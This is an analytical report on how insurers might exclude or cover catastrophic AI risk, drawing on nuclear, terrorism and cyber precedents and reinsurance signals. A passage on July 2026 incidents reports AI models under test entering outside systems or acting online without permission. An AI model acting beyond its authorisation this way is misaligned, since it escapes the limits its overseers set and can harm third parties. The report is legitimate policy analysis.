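AI is used so widely that it does become hard to trace thousands of losses to one model, whereas a reactor that has melted down is easy to identify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If the definition were unclear, ordinary insurers and the developers' insurer could each argue that the other should pay.

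*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power is the closest parallel to AI, but concedes that the causes and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. American insurers had WASH-740's estimate of the damage from a worst-case accident before they excluded nuclear hazard from liability policies. To produce a comparable estimate for AI, AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes using an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism, in which insurers estimate their total losses from a hypothetical attack.

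Insurers' capacity is another difficulty, since a $200 billion loss would be more than three times what September 11 cost them, even after adjusting for inflation. Trout expects governments to handle losses that private insurers cannot. An American law might also miss some developers, such as Chinese laboratories, which Gallagher Re thinks are only about six months behind their US competitors.

### The July 2026 incidents

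In July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI models under test had entered outside systems or acted on the internet without permission. The incidents apparently caused no substantial harm. For insurers they were near misses that showed what a model might do but cost almost nothing.

There is no good evidence that insurers changed their terms in response to OpenAI's disclosure. CSIS describes the market's reaction as "once again exclusion", but its main example is ISO's work on an exclusion for AI agents, which ISO had confirmed before the disclosure. In September, the trade press still found most insurers silent on AI.

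Cyber insurers were already adapting to more capable AI. In June, Carrier Management (2026) reported that underwriters were starting to monitor customers' systems constantly, because AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack. In Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market*, the chief executive of the insurer Arch warned that Anthropic's Mythos model might make cyber losses faster, larger and more connected without making cyber insurance unworkable.

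The muted reaction is consistent with the earlier example. A near miss may raise insurers' estimate of the odds of a catastrophe, but it doesn't destroy any capital, so an insurer that adds an exclusion can still lose customers to a competitor. American insurers changed almost nothing after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which cost them about half a billion dollars, so incidents that cost them almost nothing are unlikely to have a greater effect.

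It is still too early to be sure which pattern catastrophic AI risk is following. An insurer that decided in August to exclude AI could add the exclusion only as each policy renewed, and most reinsurance treaties have not come up for renewal since the incidents.

### How each case fares on the three dates

| Pattern | What should happen | What has happened with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory withdrawal | Most policies or treaties exclude AI before a major loss | Wording by October 2025, no loss date, no adoption date |
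| Loss-driven withdrawal | A major loss comes first, and most policies or treaties then exclude AI because of it | The same wording, no loss to respond to |
| Cyber sequence | Early wording, separate cover, and a long delay before most ordinary policies address AI | Wording and a small separate market, with most policies apparently silent |

The date of the exclusion wording does not favor any of the three patterns, because a standard exclusion can appear years before insurers use it. The main problem with the case for anticipatory withdrawal is the lack of an adoption date. Insurers have the forms and most of the approvals, so they could still fit this pattern if they attach the exclusions before a disaster.

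Nobody can yet confirm that catastrophic AI risk is following the loss-driven pattern, because no catastrophic loss has occurred and insurers have not adopted a general exclusion. But the pattern fits what insurers have done with the forms so far. If a catastrophe happened this month, many insurers would have to pay under silent policies, which neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, and any general exclusion that followed would be loss-driven.

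The cyber sequence best matches the dates for everyday AI claims, but it does not show what would make most insurers act. With cyber, a regulator was the main reason they acted, after a loss alone had not been enough.

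## Market signals that would mark a turning point

The turning point will come when insurers stop treating AI exclusions as optional and most policies or reinsurance treaties no longer cover an AI catastrophe. AI exclusions do not yet have a date of general adoption, and this would provide one. A general exclusion of injury and property damage caused by AI would count, because the exclusions published so far apply to losses of any size, but an exclusion limited to libel and similar claims would not.

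The industry has no agreed test for this, so the thresholds below are judgments based on the earlier cases.

| Signal | Where it would appear | Earlier case | December 2026 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exclusions in reinsurance treaties | Brokers' reviews after January 1 and July 1 | Led most policies (terrorism, 2002) | No reports of general use | Most liability treaties exclude injury and damage from AI |
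| Share of policies with an exclusion | A regulator's survey of insurers | Counted years after the withdrawal (viruses, 2020) | No count | Over half of general liability policies, by number and by premium |
| Exclusions without a write-back | Policy forms and brokers' reports | Came with the withdrawal (terrorism, 2001) | Some exclusions negotiable | Most insurers that exclude AI will not sell the cover back at any price |
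| Limits for AI developers | Prospectuses and the trade press | Fell after the loss (prominent buildings, 2001) | Low, but new sellers are entering | Limits on offer fall by half without a large loss |
| Orders to affirm or exclude | Lloyd's bulletins and regulators' letters | Led the withdrawal (cyber, 2019) | None | An order with a deadline for all liability or property policies |
| Required accumulation scenarios | Instructions from Lloyd's, regulators or the US Treasury | Led the withdrawal (cyber, 2017) | None known for a failed AI model | Insurers must report their total loss from one model's failure |
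| Pool, mutual or government backstop | Insurers' announcements and legislation | Pools led (nuclear); backstops followed (terrorism) | Proposals only | Insurers commit capital, or a legislature passes a law |

Either of the first two signals would set an adoption date by itself. The others would only make one more likely.

### The January 2027 reinsurance renewals

Treaty wordings are private, so outsiders depend on reinsurance brokers, who usually publish reviews soon after each big renewal date. The wider market learned from these reviews that most property treaties had begun to exclude disease in January 2021. A similar report that most liability treaties had begun to exclude AI would be the earliest reliable evidence of a general withdrawal from AI risk. The next opportunity for such a report is the January 1, 2027 renewal.

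Howden Re's *AI liability in casualty* (2026), a discussion among the reinsurance broker's liability specialists, calls that date a "natural pivot point". Howden Re expects a growing number of insurers to introduce exclusions for generative AI and AI agents in general liability policies. This forecast concerns insurers' own policies and does not say that reinsurers will insist on the exclusions. Howden Re also reports that a softening market has slowed adoption of the exclusions in the United States.

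Reinsurers have little bargaining power. Marsh Re's *2027 Renewal Outlook* (2026) projects that the capital available for reinsurance will grow by 6% in 2026, to $705 billion, although premiums fell by 7% in the first half of the year. In November, Green's *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1* (2026) forecast price cuts of more than 10%. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) predicts that customers will press reinsurers for looser terms through 2027.

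An AI exclusion is still possible, because reinsurers mostly lowered prices in 2026 but kept their terms. The liability reinsurance market is also less soft than the property market. S&P found that North American liability prices were still rising moderately, as large legal awards made losses hard to predict.

A wave of exclusions at the January renewal might not be enough to mark the turning point. If 60% of liability treaties renew then and 70% of those add an AI exclusion, 42% of all treaties will have one. That share could not pass half until a later renewal.

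Cyber insurers may respond to AI by passing more risk to reinsurers, which would leave their customers' cover intact. In *Cyber reinsurance buyers willing to explore higher cessions at Jan 1 renewals* (Musselwhite, 2026), a Marsh Re executive said some insurers were considering this. But the reinsurance business Coalition Re had seen no meaningful increase in spending, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AI uncertainty isn’t fuelling cyber reinsurance demand just yet*.

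### Counting the policies

The best evidence would be a survey of AI exclusions like the NAIC's count of virus exclusions. The NAIC did its count only after the pandemic had begun, so a count of AI exclusions might also come too late to warn anyone. Without such a survey, the evidence consists of impressions. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. The article lists Testudo, which sells AI cover, among its subjects. Howden Re sees movement mainly among surplus lines insurers. Both could be right if exclusions are spreading from a low base.

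A survey would have to measure the share of premiums affected as well as the share of policies. Suppose an insurer has 900 small customers paying $2,000 each and 100 large ones paying $100,000 each. If it excludes AI only for the large customers, 10% of its policies have the exclusion, but those policies bring in 85% of its premiums. Insurers also excluded terrorism for the largest companies first, so a count of policies alone would have understated that withdrawal.

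It would also have to look beyond clauses labeled as AI exclusions. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes insurers narrowing cover separately in cyber, directors' and employment policies, which can leave a customer with no single policy that covers the whole risk. A regulator could check for such gaps by describing a loss, such as a fire caused by a heater that had passed an AI inspection, and asking each insurer whether it would pay.

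### Exclusions with nothing sold back

An exclusion matters less if the customer can buy back the cover. *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (March 2026), by Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, says AI exclusions are becoming more common and some are extremely broad, but customers may be able to negotiate them. If underwriters stopped negotiating, that would be a more serious sign than another round of exclusion filings.

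The terms of a write-back matter too, because an insurer could agree to pay when one customer's AI causes a fire but refuse if the same fault affects many companies' systems. The heater company would then regain its everyday cover but not its cover for a catastrophe. No insurer appears to have published such a clause for AI, but it would suit insurers whose main worry is accumulation and would be easier to sell than a full exclusion.

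### Limits for AI developers

Cover for AI developers has been small compared with the claims they might face, but at least one more insurer has entered the market. Howden Re reports that Apollo's syndicate 1971, an insurer at Lloyd's, now offers developers affirmative general and product liability cover. The syndicate has a separate product for businesses that use AI and whose existing policies may not pay. Howden Re expects other Lloyd's insurers to follow.

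Insurers could raise limits for AI developers while withdrawing AI cover from ordinary policies. In the 1950s, they offered reactor operators record amounts of liability cover while excluding nuclear hazard from ordinary policies. If Apollo and its competitors offered developers $1 billion of cover each while general liability insurers excluded AI, that would repeat the pattern.

A falling policy limit can also be misleading, because a developer might buy less cover if it prefers to use its own captive insurer. Howden Re notes that AI developers are hiring experienced risk managers and that companies with large balance sheets can insure themselves. The amount of cover insurers were willing to sell is the useful figure, but a prospectus may not disclose it.

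### Orders from Lloyd's or regulators

An order from Lloyd's did more to end silent cyber cover in London than a $3 billion loss did. There has been no similar order for AI. Bulletins from the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) between late June and mid-September announced new wordings on subjects from occupational disease to the Strait of Hormuz, but none on AI.

DAC Beachcroft, quoted in *Silent AI risks drive product development and reinsurance review* (Musselwhite, 2025), expects regulators to offer guidance for now and points out that they often intervene only after the first high-profile failures. In cyber, however, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority had proposed its new rules months before NotPetya.

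An order would set a deadline, but insurers could comply by either covering AI or excluding it, so the next signal would be how many excluded it. A law that makes more companies liable for AI could also force insurers to review their wording. From December 9, 2026, a new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product. According to Howden Re, it also widens the definition of damage and the range of parties who may be liable. European product liability insurers may therefore have to decide what they cover before American ones do.

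### Required disaster scenarios

Lloyd's makes its insurers estimate what they would lose in a set of specified disasters. For most of these scenarios, Lloyd's *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance* sets the guideline that an insurer's loss before reinsurance should not exceed 80% of its required capital plus expected profit, and its loss after reinsurance should not exceed 30%.

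A new Lloyd's scenario can lead insurers to exclude a risk before any loss has occurred. Suppose an insurer has £200 million of required capital, expects £20 million of profit, and is allowed to lose up to £176 million before reinsurance and £66 million after it. If Lloyd's added a scenario in which a widely used AI model failed, and the insurer estimated a loss of £300 million, buying more reinsurance would not be enough, because the £176 million limit applies before reinsurance. The insurer would have to sell fewer policies, reduce the maximum payout on each or exclude AI.

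Lloyd's has been developing four new cyber scenarios. Its insurers had to estimate their losses from them twice in 2026, alongside the existing scenarios. There is no sign that any of the four concerns a failed AI model. Even if one did, a cyber scenario might leave out liability claims, such as those from people injured by faulty heaters. A scenario would have to include such claims to signal a turning point.

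### The Treasury's terrorism exercise and an AI version

The US Treasury runs a similar exercise for terrorism every year, known as a data call. Its Federal Insurance Office invents an attack and publishes the details, including the coordinates and the kinds of buildings hit. Each insurer estimates the claims on its affected policies, then calculates how much it would pay and how much the government would pay under the federal terrorism program. An outside statistical firm collects the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

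In the 2026 attack, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centers in Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware against a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore service. Insurers must consider property damage, economic losses and disability claims.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed in August that the government run the same kind of exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that the main obstacle to insuring AI is a lack of past losses, and that a detailed scenario can partly make up for it. Insurers already have the staff and methods to turn a scenario into an estimate. Since 2017, those that earn at least $10 million in premiums from the relevant types of insurance have had to take part in the terrorism exercise, and at least 90% respond. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

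The Treasury can also require far more insurers to take part than a private market can. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that more than 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in Lloyd's 2023 scenario exercises.

They accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, which would make it harder to describe than a bomb in one city. But they argue that many of the resulting losses would still be familiar. Insurers already estimate the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and much of that work would apply if AI had helped to cause the attack. They also think underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters.

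The proposal is strongest as a way to find accumulation. An insurer with 10,000 silent policies might discover that one faulty model could lead to claims under 4,000 of them. But it would need to know which customers use the model, and London underwriters often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI. The first AI exercise might therefore mainly show how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI, which would still be useful to a regulator.

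This kind of exercise models what an attack would cost, so an insurer could finish it with a good estimate of the loss but no better idea of the probability. The results can also be alarming. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion, more than twice what the terrorism program covers in a year.

That creates a risk that Carpenter and colleagues do not seem to consider. Insurers must offer terrorism cover by law, so they cannot withdraw it in response to a frightening estimate. No such law applies to AI. If the Treasury showed hundreds of insurers at once that one model's failure could ruin them, it might start the anticipatory withdrawal it was trying to prepare for. Congress could reduce that risk by combining the exercise with a backstop or a duty to offer cover.

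### Whether AI is a single point of failure

Insurers disagree about whether an AI scenario is necessary. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, since renamed Marsh Re, argued in 2025 that AI alone does not create a new single point of failure, meaning a shared technology whose breakdown could disrupt a large share of businesses. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the firms behind two leading cyber catastrophe models, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed because they thought too few businesses depended on AI for enough of their revenue.

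The broker's team expected AI to make cyberattacks more frequent and more severe. One analyst said that if an attacker went from 10 attacks a week to 100, the result "could start to look like an aggregation". The team also described how a single flaw might spread, for example in a free model that many companies had downloaded.

Others think the danger is already here. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes unmodeled risk concentrated around a few AI providers. CSIS compares the failure of a widely used model to terrorism or a pandemic. Howden Re makes a similar point about lawsuits against company directors.

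Much of the disagreement comes from counting different losses. Cyber modelers mainly estimate the losses when a shared service stops working. If the heater company's inspection system goes offline, staff can inspect the heaters by hand and the company loses some output. A liability insurer has more to fear from a system that keeps running but makes mistakes. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices. If many manufacturers used the same system, the claims could reach dozens of insurers without any outage for a cyber model to include.

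The modelers' conclusion also depends on how widely businesses relied on AI in 2025, and that reliance has grown. In September 2026, Marsh Re still thought AI was not creating entirely new classes of attack, but it warned that AI could help attackers find flaws in widely used software faster, causing losses for many policyholders at once. If CyberCube or Cyence added the failure of an AI provider to its standard model, reinsurers would probably start asking insurers about that risk at the next renewal.

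### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

Developers could also insure one another. In September, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposed a mutual insurer for the companies building the most advanced AI. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research.

Suppose five developers each put $2 billion into the mutual, and one of them causes a $6 billion loss. If they share it equally, each pays $1.2 billion, and the four that did not cause it pay $4.8 billion in total. Each developer would therefore have a strong reason to inspect the others' models before a loss occurs. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related plan to make developers share liability, which might lead them to set up such a mutual themselves. It notes that many of the largest US law firms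 already insure one another, although they compete for clients.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes an older precedent, the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 in Philadelphia, where tightly packed wooden houses often burned. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment.

A developer that caused a loss would pay only a fifth of it, so without strict inspections it might take more risks than it would uninsured. Members could also be reluctant to show their models to competitors. $10 billion would be far too little for a $200 billion catastrophe, though much more cover than any developer is known to have now. The proposal comes from three employees of an AI insurance company, who have a commercial interest in it.

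An announcement that ordinary insurers were forming a pool and excluding AI catastrophes from their other policies would be a stronger sign of withdrawal than a mutual owned by AI developers. Members of the nuclear pools excluded reactor accidents from their other policies because they did not want to pay twice for one disaster. A developer mutual would not give the heater company's insurer that reason to exclude AI catastrophes, unless the insurer or its reinsurer also backed the mutual.

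### Proposals for a government backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, for connected AI losses too large for private insurers. It would introduce the backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, which insurers need to set prices. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance above both.

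Neither plan has become law. Governments created the British and American terrorism backstops after reinsurers had withdrawn, so an AI backstop might confirm that the market had already turned. If Congress acted before reinsurers withdrew, a law like the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act would require insurers to offer AI cover, while a backstop for developers alone could make it easier to exclude AI from everyone else's policies.

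### Telling anticipation from a hard market

An AI exclusion can spread for reasons that have little to do with AI. Insurers that are short of capital tighten terms on many risks at once, so the state of the market when an exclusion spreads helps to show why insurers adopted it.

| What insurers do | Conditions at the time | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI but loosen other terms | Soft market, no large AI loss | Anticipation |
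| Exclude AI soon after an AI disaster, and cite it | Large insured AI loss | Loss-driven withdrawal |
| Exclude AI along with several other risks | Hard market, no large AI loss | A general shortage of capital |
| Exclude AI by a set deadline | An order from Lloyd's or a regulator | Supervision, as with cyber |

Property insurance is clearly soft. The broker WTW expects prices for large property programs to fall by as much as 25% in 2027 (Recamara, 2026, *Excess casualty rates may be peaking as property keeps falling, WTW says*). But it expects prices to rise by 10% or more for car liability and the more troubled kinds of umbrella insurance.

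Many of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies. If those insurers attach them in 2027, they may simply be tightening terms in a difficult class of business. An AI exclusion in a property policy whose price had just fallen by 20% would be much better evidence that insurers were anticipating AI losses. If an insurer excluded AI for companies that rely on it heavily but still covered it for similar companies that barely use it, a general shortage of capital would be an unlikely explanation.

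A disaster unrelated to AI could still make the evidence harder to interpret by raising prices and reducing cover across the whole insurance market. It would probably have to be enormous, because S&P thinks reinsurers could withstand industry losses of more than $300 billion without the capital of the large companies it tracks falling below its strictest standard.

### False signals and opposite signals

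Filings that insurers never use are the most common false signal. A new clause can also be a precaution against something that may not happen. In September 2026, the Lloyd's Market Association rewrote a terrorism endorsement in case the US program lapses at the end of 2027, although the House had already voted to extend it. Similarly, an AI clause from the association would not be enough to mark a turning point until insurers or reinsurers began to use it.

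Surveys of industry expectations are also weak evidence. In Gallagher's *How is the insurance industry likely to respond to emerging AI-related exposures?*, 35% of respondents expected AI exclusions and 40% expected new AI policies. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and they were predicting what insurers would do rather than reporting their policies' terms.

Some developments point the other way. *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026) reports that the head of cyber at the insurer HSB argues for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber insurance. If most cyber insurers agreed, a company hit by such an attack would not have to prove that a human had carried it out. Higher limits for ordinary businesses, and AI cover included in standard policies at no extra charge, would also suggest that insurers were becoming more comfortable with the risk.

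The clearest opposite signal would be a reinsurance treaty, with a limit in the billions, that expressly covered losses to many customers from the failure of one AI model. Insurers could then keep covering AI losses under ordinary policies without risking their own capital on every model their customers use.
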